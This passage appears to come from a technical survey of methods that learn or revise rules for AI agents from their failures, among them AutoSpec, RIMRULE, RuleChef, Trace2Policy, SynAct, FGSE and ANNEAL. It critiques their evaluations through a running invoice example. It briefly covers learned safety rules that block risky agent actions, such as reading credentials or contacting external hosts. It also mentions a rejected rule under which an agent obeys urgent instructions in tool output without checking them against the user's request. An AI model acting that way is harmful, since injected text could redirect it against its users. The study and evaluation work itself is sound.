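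If the forest still makes the decisions, deleting an extracted rule changes only the description of the forest. Editing rules can correct the system only if the rules themselves make the decisions. Even then, rules trained on the forest's predictions instead of the true outcomes may preserve the forest's mistakes.

The same issue arises when the opaque model is an agent trained by trial and error. In 2025, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, used RIPPER to extract rules from an agent's choices in Pac-Man and driving simulations. One rule, for example, recorded that the Pac-Man agent avoided trying to go north when a wall was in the way. They extended the rules to symmetrical situations and found that enforcing some of them improved the agent's performance. Such a rule comes from a pattern in the agent's past behaviour,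 and its origin alone does not show whether that behaviour was good or bad.

### Revising expert rules with AutoSpec

AutoSpec is closer to R17's history, because it starts with rules already in use and changes them in response to mistakes. In a June 2026 preprint, *AUTOSPEC*, Ma, Zhou and colleagues apply it to safety rules that block dangerous actions by agents. People label traces as safe or unsafe, and AutoSpec runs the current rules over them. The counterexamples are unsafe traces that the rules allow, which call for a broader rule, and safe traces that the rules block, which call for a narrower one.

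AutoSpec looks for the right change using inductive logic programming, a family of methods that learn logical rules from examples and background facts. The facts record which predicates, or yes-or-no properties such as "reads credentials" or "contacts an external host", hold at each step of a trace. A solver looks for the smallest combination of predicates that is true of every missed unsafe trace and of no wrongly blocked safe trace. AutoSpec uses these predicates to propose edits, which can add or drop a condition, add an exception or add a separate rule. It tests the proposed edits on all the labelled traces, keeps the best one if it improves the overall score, and then repeats the cycle.

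For invoices, the starting rule might be "reject if there is no domestic tax number". This would wrongly block F1, F2 and F3, so the program could add the exception "unless the supplier has a foreign address". If G1, the German manufacturer with a domestic branch, then got through, the program could add a rule to reject invoices with no domestic tax number from suppliers with a domestic branch. To make these changes, it would need predicates for foreign addresses and domestic branches. AutoSpec had only 16 to 24 predicates in each domain, and people had to supply them.

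Of the methods here, AutoSpec yields the most useful provenance. For each counterexample, it records which rule fired and which predicate failed, so a company could link each edit to the failures that prompted it. Ma and colleagues use this information to guide the repair, but they do not describe a permanent record for each finished rule. The labels also apply to whole traces, so a record might identify a bad session without identifying the action that made it bad. AutoSpec also has no equivalent of the cornerstone check. It can accept an edit that corrects five traces but breaks one that was previously right, because the overall score can still rise.

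The evaluation used 191 traces of agents running code and 100 of simulated household robots. The table gives F1 scores, treating unsafe traces as the positive class.

| Method | Code | Robots |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert rules | 0.698 | 0.493 |
| Language model shown ten labelled examples | 0.813 | 0.881 |
| AutoSpec without inductive logic programming | 0.480 | 0.667 |
| AutoSpec, main result | 0.980 | 0.933 |
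| AutoSpec, separate test on 30% of traces | 0.957 | 0.842 |

The expert rules were too strict for code, where they wrongly blocked 31 safe traces, and too lax for robots, where they missed 35 of the 52 unsafe traces. In its main results, AutoSpec reduced the false alarms for code to two and the misses for robots to three, but raised the false alarms for robots from zero to four.

Ma and colleagues present the main results as scores on held-out traces, but the published counts do not support that. The robot results include all 52 unsafe traces in the data set, leaving none for learning. For code, the precision and recall figures imply 48 unsafe traces in AutoSpec's test and 38 in the tests of the other methods. The separate test, in which AutoSpec learned from 70% of the traces and was scored on the other 30%, is better evidence. It still suggests a large improvement over the expert rules.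 AutoSpec's robot score in that test is below the language model's 0.881, although the two were not tested on the same traces. The code data may also have been easier than real work, because a language model generated the safe traces with instructions to avoid triggering the security predicates from which AutoSpec builds its rules.

Ten practitioners compared AutoSpec's rules with the language model's explanations in four scenarios. On a five-point scale, they rated the rules 4.97 for ease of understanding and the explanations 3.45. For ease of modification, the ratings were 4.83 and 2.73. Participants could point to the exact predicate they would change, but doubted that they could reword a prompt without unintended effects. The study did not measure whether their suggested edits worked, so the modification ratings are only opinions.

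## Having a language model write rules from failures

AutoSpec depends on predicates that people supply, but a language model can write a new condition, in words or code, from the trace of a failed task. The model can also generate an explanation of the failure, which can be wrong even if the rule works.

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Collect the traces of failed tasks.
2. Group the failures that seem to have the same cause.
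3. Have a model propose a rule that would have prevented them.
4. Merge or remove duplicate rules.
5. Store each remaining rule with the failures behind it.

To get R17, the company would collect failures F1, F2 and F3, notice that the agent stopped at the missing tax number in all three, and ask a model for a rule. If the company had earlier asked for a rule about F3 alone and got "accept Japanese invoices without a domestic tax number", it could delete that rule, because R17 would already cover it.

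Four systems from 2026 follow parts of this procedure. *RIMRULE* (Gao, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to write advice for agents that call tools. RuleChef (Kovács and colleagues) uses a model to write regular expressions. *Trace2Policy* (Zha, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at a large delivery company that decides appeals over liability for damaged parcels. *SYNACT* (Liu, Li and Klinkner, 2026) uses a strong model as an expert that writes advice for a weaker agent. *RIMRULE* appeared in the July 2026 conference proceedings of the Association for Computational Linguistics. The evidence on the other three systems comes from their builders' preprints.

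| Step | RIMRULE | RuleChef | Trace2Policy | SynAct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A failed trace and a correct one | Outputs that differ from the labels | Decisions that differ from an auditor's | Repeated runs of the same task |
| Grouping | None before writing | By type of error | By what is wrong with the rules | By an expert model, in one call |
| Form of the rules | If-then sentences in a prompt | Regular expressions | A written rule document, later Python code | Two to four lines of advice |
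| Merging | Delete or broaden rules to reduce description length | A model proposes mergers and deletions | Edits to the shared document | The expert revises the advice each round |

### What counts as a failure

RIMRULE runs an agent on training questions and keeps the traces that end in a wrong answer or stop early. It pairs each one with a correct trace for the same question, so the model that writes the rule can compare them. The comparison helps a lot, but someone has to supply the correct traces. For F1, the clerk would have to log every step of a proper check instead of just overturning the rejection.

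Trace2Policy adds less work, because it compares the system's decisions with those that human auditors make anyway. In live use, however, the auditors see the system's recommendation before they decide, and Zha and colleagues warn that this may make them more likely to agree with it. If the clerk had gone along with the rejection of F1, the company would have counted the decision as a success.

RuleChef usually works from human labels, but it can also learn from another model's answers. In the test on bank customers' questions, it produced 40 rules from 50 such answers. The rules covered 49.5% of the test questions and were right on 96.0% of those. In this mode, a failure is a disagreement with the other model's answer, which may be wrong.

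SynAct does not need a failure to start with. It runs each training task eight times and looks for a point where different runs faced the same situation but took different actions. It scores that decision by the mutual information between the action and the final outcome:

I = H(O) − Σₐ wₐ H(O | a)

Here O is the outcome, H is entropy (a measure of uncertainty, in bits), and wₐ is the share of runs that took action a. Suppose the agent processes F1 eight times. Four runs stop at the missing tax number and reject the invoice, and the other four carry on and accept it. The outcomes are evenly split, so H(O) is 1 bit. Knowing the action removes all of that uncertainty, so the score is also 1 bit. If all eight runs reject the invoice whatever they do at that point, the score is 0.

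The calculation works without knowing which outcome is right. Two actions that lead to different wrong outcomes also get a positive score, so SynAct can find important decisions in tasks the agent never completes correctly. However, the scoring may not improve the resulting advice. In an early comparison across eight agent-benchmark combinations, choosing decisions by score raised accuracy by an average of 12.5 percentage points, against 8.2 for random choice. In the final tests, across 16 combinations, four ways of choosing (including random choice) gave similar gains of 6.6 to 7.6 points after one round.

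### Grouping by cause

RuleChef groups errors by whether the rules missed a phrase, marked one they shouldn't have, or gave one the wrong type. An early set of rules can produce thousands of errors, too many to fit in a prompt. The model therefore gets the total for each group and a few examples, along with the current rules and their precision.

Trace2Policy groups errors by what is wrong with the rules. A rule is *missing* if no rule covers the case, *wrong* if it covers the case but prescribes the wrong action, and *conflicting* if another matching rule prescribes a different action. F1 is an example of a missing rule if the company has no rule for foreign suppliers. G1, the German manufacturer with a domestic branch, is an example of a wrong rule, because R17 covers the invoice and lets it through. Within these categories, Trace2Policy also groups errors by root cause, so that one edit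 can correct several. In one round, six errors came from two causes, and two edits corrected four of them.

SynAct leaves the grouping to the expert, which in the experiments was Claude Opus 4.6, not a person. The expert receives all the selected decisions in a single call, each with the task's goal, two different actions, and what happened after them. It names the recurring failure modes and counts the cases each one explains. It then writes two to four lines of advice on the most common modes that a fixed rule could repair, and describes the mistake the advice should prevent.

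In one example from a crafting game, the expert received 49 decisions in about 27,000 characters of text. Twenty of the decisions came from tasks where all eight runs had failed. The expert advised the agent to check that it had every ingredient before trying to craft an item, and not to repeat a failing command more than twice in a row.

Counting failures helps separate recurring problems from isolated mistakes, but the model also does the counting. If it reports that a failure mode explains 30 cases, nobody can check the claim without knowing which 30. Asking the model to list the cases as well as count them would let a person check a sample, and the rule's record could then cite those cases as its sources.

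Larger batches of evidence did not always help. In an earlier set of SynAct tests, the average gain was 9.2 points when the expert received the top quarter of the ranked decisions, but 6.8 when it received the top half. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger batch contained too many different problems for one short piece of advice.

At this stage, RIMRULE has the model write a rule for each failure separately, without grouping the failures. The order of the failures therefore does not affect what the model writes, unlike with ripple-down rules, where order matters.

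### Turning one failure into a general rule

One of RIMRULE's training questions concerned the name of the maternal grandfather of Viacheslav I of Kiev. The agent asked a genealogy tool for the grandfather directly, and the tool found no data. From this failure, the model wrote a rule to break questions about family relationships into steps, such as finding the mother first and then her father.

The model's instructions forbid details specific to the question or the tool, so the rule doesn't mention Viacheslav. This makes the rule useful for other families, but readers can trace it to the failure behind it only through a stored link, because the wording doesn't identify the failure.

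RIMRULE then adds the proposed rule to the prompt, reruns the same question, and keeps the rule only if the agent does better. It also translates each rule into a standard form with fields for topic, context, action, priority and type of tool. This form makes rules easier to compare and retrieve, but the agent still receives them as ordinary sentences.

A language model can have trouble writing a valid edit. In an automated version of Trace2Policy, the model has to quote the passage it is changing, and a program checks that the quotation occurs exactly once in the rule document. In one run, the program rejected 11 of the first 35 attempts. About half of these passed after the model tried again.

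### What merging does to the link with a failure

Writing a rule for every failure produces a lot of overlap. RIMRULE reduces it by minimising description length, a criterion that RIPPER also uses. For a set of rules H, the total is

L = α Σ ℓ(r) − [k log p + (n − k) log(1 − p)]

where ℓ(r) is the length of rule r in the standard form, and α sets the cost of length. Of the n stored failures, the rules correct k, and p = k/n. The program tries deleting each rule, or broadening it from one tool to a category of tools. It keeps a change if the total falls.

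Suppose the rules correct 80 out of 100 failures. The second part of the formula is then 72.2 bits. If deleting a rule leaves 79 corrected, that part rises to 74.1 bits, so the program deletes the rule only if that saves more than about 2 bits in the first part.

One weakness of the formula is that correcting 20 failures out of 100 gives the same result as correcting 80, because swapping k and n − k changes nothing. When the rules correct fewer than half of the failures, losing another correction lowers the total. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that correcting no failures would also minimise this part, but reply that the program starts with rules that already work well. That addresses the problem only if those rules correct more than half of the failures. Their choice of α gives some further protection, since they pick the value that gives the best accuracy on the stored failures after merging.

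Merging the rules improved accuracy on new questions. On ToolHop, a benchmark of questions that require several tool calls, it cut the number of rules from 72 to 67 and raised accuracy from 27.6% to 31.1%. On BFCL, which tests whether a model calls the right function, it cut the number from 151 to 121 and raised accuracy from 54.8% to 56.6%. When a language model merged the rules instead, accuracy was about the same as without merging on ToolHop (27.5%) and worse on BFCL (52.1%).

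However, merging can make a rule's provenance incomplete. Suppose F1, F2 and F3 each lead to a slightly different version of R17. The program keeps the version written for F2, which also corrects F1 and F3, and deletes the others. If each rule's record lists only the failure that prompted it, R17's record will list only F2. An auditor who discovers that F2's supplier had a domestic branch would conclude that R17 had no basis, although F1 and F3 still support it.

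Broadening a rule can also extend it beyond the evidence for it. A rule written after a failure with one tool may now cover ten tools, while its record still cites only the original failure, which is evidence about just one of them.

RIMRULE's published algorithm returns only the finished rules. But to calculate k, the program must determine which failures the rules correct, so a company could save those results. R17's record could then list the failure that prompted the surviving version separately from the other failures the rule corrects. When the program deletes a duplicate, it should transfer the duplicate's sources to the rule that replaces it.

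The other systems need similar records. RuleChef's model can combine or delete several rules at once, and SynAct's expert rewrites its advice after each round. In Trace2Policy's Python code, the developers label edits with a date and sometimes a reason, such as the share of false rejections an old rule caused. These labels are useful, but a reader still needs case numbers to check the reasons.

### Gains on new tasks

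RIMRULE's rules improved the accuracy of Llama 3.2, a small language model, on questions it had not seen.

| Test | Questions | Without rules | With rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolHop, random sample | 70 | 26.5% | 31.1% |
| ToolHop, unfamiliar tools | 51 | 35.1% | 43.1% |
| BFCL, random sample | 175 | 50.1% | 56.6% |
| BFCL, unfamiliar tools | 143 | 45.0% | 48.5% |

The results on unfamiliar tools are the most encouraging, because the rules could not simply repeat what the model had learned about those tools in training. The ToolHop tests are small, though, and each gain is only three or four correct answers.

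Rules written from Llama 3.2's failures also helped other models. On random samples from the two benchmarks, three other models improved in five of six comparisons. The exception was GPT-4o, which did slightly worse on ToolHop. A rule's record should name the model that failed, because an agent may be following advice based on mistakes it would not have made.

SynAct improved accuracy in all 16 combinations of agent and benchmark, by an average of 8.3 points after one round and 11.7 in the best of ten rounds. The second figure is too favourable because Liu and colleagues used the test results to pick the best round. The test procedure also favours SynAct. The agent first tries each task without the advice, and only tasks that the benchmark's own checker marks as failed can get a second attempt with it, so the advice can never turn a success into a failure. An invoice agent has no such checker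 unless a clerk reviews its decisions.

Liu and colleagues tested how much this procedure contributes by applying it to advice from two competing methods. Across 12 combinations, the competitors gained 4.6 and 5.0 points, compared with 8.2 for SynAct. SynAct's own advice worked best, but the other methods' advice still produced more than half of that gain.

### Repeated patching

Kovács and colleagues measured the effect of patching by adding one part of RuleChef at a time. The task was to find personal information in the European court decisions. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for information with a regular format (such as dates) and information that depends on meaning (such as people's names).

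| Procedure | Regular format | Depends on meaning | Rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| One round of rule writing | 74.2 | 7.4 | 31 |
| Add patches for failures | 63.2 | 38.2 | 38 |
| Also test patches on held-out cases | 83.5 | 44.4 | 36 |
| Also have a model direct the work, three rounds | 80.9 | 35.9 | 21 |
| The same, eight rounds | 81.7 | 47.8 | 9 |

Patching greatly improved the rules for people and places but made those for dates and case numbers worse, because the model had written patterns that fitted the failures it saw and did badly on other cases. Rejecting patches that failed on held-out cases raised the scores for dates and case numbers above where they had started. Each row is a single run, and repeated runs varied by about three points even for regular formats, so the differences among the last three scores in that column mean little.

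In a separate test on 127 complete court decisions, RuleChef's 22 rules had a precision of 0.738 and a recall of 0.719. Longformer, a neural model that other researchers had trained specifically for the task, had a precision of 0.836 and a recall of 0.919. A general-purpose neural model had much lower precision than the rules (0.441) but higher recall (0.906).

Recall matters especially in anonymisation because one missed name can reveal who a document is about. RuleChef missed 28% of all identifying phrases and 17% of those that directly identify a person. Its rules are easy to inspect, but a court could not rely on them alone. The comparison with Longformer is also uneven, because RuleChef learned from 1,000 short excerpts and Longformer from 1,013 full documents.

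People can correct such rules by giving feedback in plain language. Kovács and colleagues wrote one sentence of feedback on each of three faulty rules, including the quantity pattern that wrongly matched case numbers. RuleChef then revised the rules in 92 seconds, using two calls to a language model. The F1 score rose from 5.7 to 35.6 for quantities, from 45.4 to 48.8 for case numbers and other codes, and from 53.4 to 54.0 for people.

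The score for demographic details fell from 40.4 to 37.7, although nobody had asked for a change there. Regular expressions give the same results every time, so the repair must have changed a rule for demographic details or the way other rules overlapped with it. In a ripple-down rule base, by contrast, the position of a new exception limits the cases it can affect.

### Eight rounds in Trace2Policy

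Zha and colleagues report that the accuracy of Trace2Policy's rules rose from about 70% to 79.6% after eight rounds of correction and conversion to Python. Those figures come from different sets of cases, so their difference does not measure the improvement. The table lists the results separately, with the average for five models in the top row. The prompted results in the other rows are for Claude Opus 4.6.

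| Cases | No rules | First rules | Rules after eight rounds | Python code | Approve every appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 111 used to refine the rules | 70.3% | 69.2% | 78.9% | – | – |
| 139 held-out cases | 82.7% | 74.1% | 77.2% | 74.1% | 77.0% |
| 993 from production | 43.8% | – | 69.8% | 79.6% | 74.6% |

Eight rounds of corrections raised accuracy by almost ten points on the 111 cases that guided them. On the held-out cases, the refined rules were more accurate than the first ones, but less accurate than using no rules, and they had almost the same accuracy as approving every appeal. The refined rules did help Opus catch more of the appeals it should have rejected (90%, compared with 56% without rules), but it also wrongly rejected more appeals, so its overall accuracy was lower.

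The code was 9.8 points more accurate than the prompted rules on the 993 production cases. Zha and colleagues caution that converting the rules to code does not explain the whole gain, because developers kept improving the code during a 22-day deployment. The code omitted at least one rule that the prompt contained. On the 139 held-out cases, it approved 23 appeals that it should have rejected, and prompted versions of the rules correctly rejected 22 of those.

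The 993 cases were also the code's training benchmark. On a separate set of 1,462 production cases, the code scored 77.3%, while approving everything would have scored 76.6%. The clearer benefits of conversion are that the code gives the same answer each time and needs no model calls. When no specific rule settles a case, the code approves the appeal by default. Sending these unresolved cases to Opus instead reduced accuracy by 1.0 to 4.3 points, mainly because Opus rejected too many appeals.

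People carried out the eight rounds, which took about 70 hours of expert time. In the automated version, a language model diagnosed the errors and edited the rules for $5 to $10 per run. On the 139 held-out cases, Opus averaged 80.6% over three runs with the model-edited rules, better than with the human-edited rules but worse than with no rules. On four public benchmarks, the first rules added 7.0 points to accuracy. Automated refinement added only 1.0 more point on average, and it reduced accuracy on one benchmark.

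### Two explanations for F1

A trace marked only "failed" does not show which of its steps caused the failure. Working this out is called the credit assignment problem. When a language model names a cause, its guess goes into the record beside the actual failure, and a reader may take both as fact.

Suppose the trace of F1 shows that the agent read the PDF, opened the supplier's register entry, found no domestic tax number on the invoice, and rejected it. The register entry included the Norwegian address. At least two explanations fit this trace:

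- The agent noticed the address but did not know that foreign suppliers need no domestic tax number. R17 supplies the missing knowledge.
- The agent knew about foreign suppliers but overlooked the address in a long register entry. It needs an instruction to note the supplier's country before checking tax details.

The trace doesn't show which explanation is correct, because it contains the text the register returned but not which parts influenced the model. Rerunning F1 with R17 in the prompt doesn't show this either, because R17 mentions foreign addresses and may lead the agent to notice the address it had overlooked. The invoice would then pass under either explanation, and RIMRULE's check would accept the rule.

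The cause still matters for other invoices. An agent that overlooks addresses might also reject a foreign invoice for charging no domestic sales tax, a mistake that R17 does not cover. To find the cause, the company could rerun F1 several times without R17, but with "supplier's country: Norway" at the top of the prompt. If the agent now accepts the invoice, it probably overlooked the address before. If it still rejects it, it probably does not know about the exemption.

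The credit problem is smaller in RuleChef's tasks, where an error has a definite location, such as a case number that the rules missed. RIMRULE's correct traces also help, because they show where the agent left a successful path. For F1, the correct trace would continue to the arithmetic check after finding no tax number, which locates the mistake but doesn't show which of the two explanations is right.

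SynAct's repeated runs can show that runs that stop early tend to reject the invoice, while those that continue tend to accept it. Liu and colleagues note that this is only an association, which a hidden factor could produce. If the address was overlooked in some runs, that would explain both the early stop and the rejection.

Diagnoses of failures are sometimes wrong. In the third round of Trace2Policy's development, the team added a rule to reject appeals that showed a code for shared liability. They had not realised that the software displays the current code, which a reviewer may have just changed as part of the appeal. The problem became apparent two rounds later, when accuracy on that round's cases fell to 70%. In a SynAct test with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the expert, the model recommended the action that its evidence showed to be a mistake.

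R17's record should therefore separate the event from the explanation. Anyone can confirm from the trace and the correction that the agent rejected F1 and the clerk overturned the decision. The explanation, that the agent did not know about the exemption, is a hypothesis, so the record should name whoever proposed it and include any rerun that tested it. If the hypothesis is wrong, the company can correct it and still keep F1 as evidence of a mistake.

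## Testing a rule before it is admitted

After writing R17, the company can rerun F1 with the rule in place. If the agent now handles the invoice correctly, R17 can correct that failure, but so could a rule that said "accept every invoice". An admission test, which a proposed rule must pass before it enters the rule store, therefore has to include other cases. The test's quality matters because an agent keeps any rule that passes, even one that makes the agent worse, as *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) points out.

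Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, tested whether the lessons an agent writes from its failures help it on new tasks as well as on those it failed. They chose tasks that the agent had already failed three times, let it write lessons from further failures, and gave it no feedback on its results. The agent then retried the failed tasks and attempted new ones. Across ten language models and three ways of storing lessons, the lessons helped the agent complete some of the tasks it had failed, but they rarely improved its results on new tasks and sometimes made them worse.

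Wrong lessons explain part of this. Depending on the model and task, 25% to 53% of the updates the researchers reviewed misidentified the cause of the failure. But when Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons they had verified by hand, in four of five set-ups the agents still did no better on new tasks than with no lessons. These lessons were correct but too closely tied to the details of the original task. The company is better placed than these agents because it has the clerk's corrections, but it still should not expect a successful retry of F1 to predict much about other invoices.

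An agent that edits its own weights instead of writing rules can have the same problem. In *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026), one edit consistently improved an agent's results on practice games but not on 256 held-out games, so the agent withdrew it.

### Lessons that help some cases and harm others

In *When Should Agents Remember?*, Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026) checked whether learned lessons did harm, as well as whether they failed to help. In an exploratory study, an agent wrote a free-form lesson after each task. The researchers added the lesson to the agent's prompt and compared the agent's scores with and without the lesson on four groups of cases. The last column shows what the groups might contain for R17.

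| Group | Cases | Invoice example |
|---|---|---|
| Source replay | The original task and slight variations | F1 with a different date |
| Near transfer | The same problem with different details | A Brazilian supplier with no domestic tax number |
| Boundary contrast | Similar-looking tasks where the lesson should not apply | G1, the German manufacturer with a domestic branch |
| Archived success | Tasks the agent already handles correctly | A domestic invoice that the agent rightly rejects |

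Many lessons improved the agent's results on the near-transfer cases but worsened them on the boundary cases. Broad lessons did more harm than specific ones, both on the boundary cases and on tasks the agent had previously solved. Errors accumulated as the agent stored more lessons, especially when the researchers selected lessons only by whether they improved results on the original task. Some harmful lessons were good rules with too broad a condition, and narrowing the condition reduced the harm while keeping much of the benefit.

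### Stating a rule so that it can fail a test

The same preprint introduces falsification-gated self-evolution (FGSE), a method that treats each proposed rule as a hypothesis and looks for cases that refute it. A language model drafts the rule in four parts. For R17, they could be:

- **Condition:** the register gives a foreign address, and the invoice has no domestic tax number.
- **Behaviour change:** do not reject on that ground, and carry on with the remaining checks.
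- **Expected effect:** whenever the condition holds, the trace shows that the agent went on to check the arithmetic.
- **Verifier:** a program that compares the agent's decision with the clerk's and gives a score from 0 to 1.

A run can pass the verifier without showing the expected effect. If the agent misreads a phone number as a tax number and accepts F1, the verifier gives full marks even though R17 had nothing to do with the result. The expected effect must also include the words "whenever the condition holds". Otherwise, an agent that correctly left a domestic invoice alone could fail the test for not showing the effect.

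FGSE applies the rule temporarily and runs the agent with and without it on the same three sets of test cases, or probes. Target probes meet the rule's condition but differ from the original failure in wording or other details. Falsification probes include cases close to the edge of the condition, similar cases that do not meet it, and decoys that look like targets but need different treatment. Regression probes are cases the agent already gets right.

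The probes come from stored tasks, variations on the original task, and new tasks that a language model writes. With about eight probes per rule, choosing probes to suit the rule exposed roughly twice as many bad rules as choosing them at random.

For each probe x, let Δ(x) be the agent's score with the rule minus its score without it. FGSE then calculates three quantities:

G = the average of Δ(x) over the target probes

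P = the share of falsification probes where Δ(x) < −ε or the expected effect is missing

D = the average of max(0, −Δ(x)) over the regression probes

Here, G is the gain, P is the falsification failure rate, D is the regression damage, and ε is the largest fall in score that FGSE tolerates. D counts only losses, so doing better on one old case cannot make up for doing worse on another. FGSE admits the rule if

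G ≥ η, P ≤ δ and D ≤ β

where η, δ and β are limits that the user sets. In the experiments, they were 0.03, 0.05 and 0.01, with ε at zero. The default number of falsification probes was 16. One failure in 16 is 6.25%, so a rule had to pass them all.

If a rule has enough gain but does too much harm, FGSE can narrow its condition once. It looks for a simple condition that keeps the probes the rule handled well and excludes those it harmed, and proceeds only if that condition separates the two groups almost completely. It then builds new probes, repeats the test, and rejects the rule if it fails again.

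Under one proposed rule, an agent would edit the existing calendar entry whenever a request mentioned "reschedule". The rule failed three of 16 falsification probes, because some requests were for a second event or only a changed reminder. FGSE narrowed it to requests to change the time of a single matching event, which reduced the gain from 10.4% to 7.6% and the failures to zero. Under another rule, an agent would obey urgent instructions in a tool's output without checking them against the user's request. This rule improved results on several target probes but failed five of 16 falsification probes. FGSE rejected it because no narrower condition separated the good cases from the bad.

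### R17 in the admission test

Suppose the company tests R17 this way before approving it, with limits of 0.10 for gain, 0.10 for falsification failures and 0.02 for regression damage. All the figures are invented.

| Measure | Limit | First draft | Narrowed draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean gain on 20 target probes | At least 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Failures in 25 falsification probes | At most 0.10 | 4 (0.16) | 1 (0.04) |
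| Losses among 50 solved cases | At most 0.02 | 1 (0.02) | 0 |
| Result | | Narrow and retest | Admit |

The first draft of R17 corrects 12 of the 20 target invoices. The agent already handled the other eight correctly, so the mean gain is 12/20. The rule loses one case, which is exactly the limit, but its four falsification failures exceed the limit. All four involve foreign suppliers with a domestic branch, whose invoices the agent now accepts without a domestic tax number.

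The company adds "and the register lists no domestic branch" to the condition. The narrowed rule corrects 11 target invoices and fails one falsification probe, from a supplier whose new branch is not yet in the register. The rule meets all three limits.

The second set of 25 falsification invoices must be new. The company chose the extra condition because of the first four failures, so the narrowed rule was almost certain to pass a test on those invoices. *Skill2Real* (2026), which describes a system for learning robot skills, also requires a revised proposal to have its own validation evidence. RuleChef's held-out cases and Agent Gym's check for unintended matches also help catch a rule that is too broad.

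### What a small sample can support

The narrowed draft failed 4% of its falsification probes, but that does not establish that its true failure rate is below 10%. The simplest case to calculate is a rule with no failures. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of passing n independent probes is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the largest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result:

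p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 25 probes with no failures, this one-sided 95% bound is about 11%. The narrowed draft had one failure, which raises the bound to about 18%. To support a limit of 10%, the company would need 29 probes with no failures or 46 with one.

RuleChef's Wilson lower bound makes a similar allowance for success rates. If a rule was right in a share s of n cases, the bound is

[s + z²/2n − z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

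with z = 1.96 at the usual 95% level. It is about 0.34 for two cases right out of two, which was the development record of RuleChef's faulty quantity pattern, and 0.89 for 95 out of 100. (The Wilson figure is the lower end of a two-sided interval, so it is slightly stricter than the one-sided bound on failures.)

These calculations assume that the probes are independent and represent the cases the company cares about. Falsification probes are designed to find faults in the condition and are deliberately difficult, so a 4% failure rate on them does not mean that 4% of ordinary invoices will go wrong. To estimate the error rate in daily work, the company would need a random sample of the invoices that R17 covers.

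The FGSE experiments admitted rules without accounting for this uncertainty. Tang and colleagues prove that a rule is likely to stay within the limits in general if confidence bounds calculated from fresh probes are within them. But the test they ran compares the observed averages with the limits, so the theorem does not cover it. A rule with no failures on 16 falsification probes could still have a failure rate of 17%, over three times the limit of 5%. With eight target probes, the theorem's 95% bound is more than 2 below the observed gain, which cannot exceed 1, so no rule could have passed a test that used the bound.

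Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, built uncertainty into the admission test for an agent that repairs computer programs. They resample the probe results many times to estimate a lower bound on a new rule's gain. The rule is admitted only if this lower bound shows a gain on the current type of task and any harm on earlier types stays within a small tolerance. Over 27 sequences of tasks, the agent accumulated 63 rules, and the researchers did not observe it accepting a harmful one. However, each comparison could involve as few as four tasks. If a rule improves all four by the same amount, every resample gives the same average, so the bound shows no uncertainty. For four probes, the formula for a clean result gives a possible failure rate of 53%.

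### FGSE's results

Tang and colleagues compared FGSE with several earlier methods for storing an agent's experience. WebArena contains tasks on websites, and AppWorld contains tasks completed through apps. A harmful update is an admitted rule that later worsens results on held-out cases.

| Method | Language model | WebArena success | AppWorld completion | Falsification failures | Regression damage | Harmful updates |
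|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CER, hybrid version | GPT-4o | 36.7% | 44.3% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 11.5% |
| A-Mem | GPT-4o-mini | 14.9% | 30.4% | 13.2% | 3.8% | 8.7% |
| ACE, online version | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 26.4% | 68.2% | 11.6% | 3.3% | 7.9% |
| FGSE | GPT-4o-mini | 38.6% | 74.4% | 6.2% | 1.8% | 4.5% |
| FGSE | GPT-4o | 39.2% | 76.6% | 5.5% | 1.5% | 4.0% |
| FGSE | DeepSeek-V3.1 | 39.8% | 78.8% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |

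FGSE did better than each earlier method when both used the same language model. It also scored highest on simulated customer service, with 0.724 for retail and 0.487 for airlines. The best earlier scores were 0.692 and 0.460, from an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Comparisons with parts of FGSE removed are better evidence about the admission test. Without falsification probes, harmful updates rose from 3.6% to 10.6%, while AppWorld completion fell by only 3.0 points. A company that looked only at completed tasks could easily miss most of the damage. Replacing the four-part rules with free-form notes raised harmful updates slightly more, to 11.3%. Without narrowing, harmful updates rose only to 4.4%, but AppWorld completion fell by 3.4 points, probably because FGSE then discarded useful rules it could have repaired.

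In one run, FGSE admitted 104 of 380 proposed rules. It rejected another 101 that would have passed a test based on gain alone. These 101 rules failed an average of 22.8% of their falsification probes.

Some of the published figures are inconsistent. The admitted rules in that run reportedly failed an average of 1.28% of their falsification probes, but under the default settings a rule with even one failure could not pass. A breakdown by benchmark gives harmful-update rates from 1.9% to 13.1%, and only four of the 14 rates are below the headline 3.6%. Another group therefore needs to confirm the size of FGSE's advantage, although removing the falsification probes has a large effect in the expected direction.

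### ANNEAL's sequence of checks

*ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) combines several kinds of test with a way to undo mistakes. The system edits the stored description of each action an agent can take, including the conditions for taking it. In one example, hotel bookings failed because company policy blocked corporate cards on certain dates. A language model proposed a patch adding the condition that the card must not be blocked on the dates of the stay.

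ANNEAL first gives the patch a score:

0.40 × plausibility + 0.25 × consistency + 0.25 × utility − 0.10 × risk

Each patch is scored on plausibility, consistency, utility and risk. Plausibility depends on the probability that the language model assigns to the patch, given the failure. Consistency is 1 if the patch creates no logical contradiction and 0 otherwise. Utility is the share of 20 similar past failures that the patch would have prevented, with half credit for those it would only have made less serious. Risk combines the chance that the patch violates a stated value with the share of other rules it affects. The score is reduced slightly if the evaluation exceeds its budget.

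A patch needs a score of at least 0.18. This threshold is low, since consistency alone contributes 0.25, but a person must approve any patch that scores below 0.5 or carries a high risk. The heavy weight on plausibility is questionable because a language model may assign a high probability to its own mistake. However, Hakim and colleagues report that plausibility agreed well with human judgements on 200 patches.

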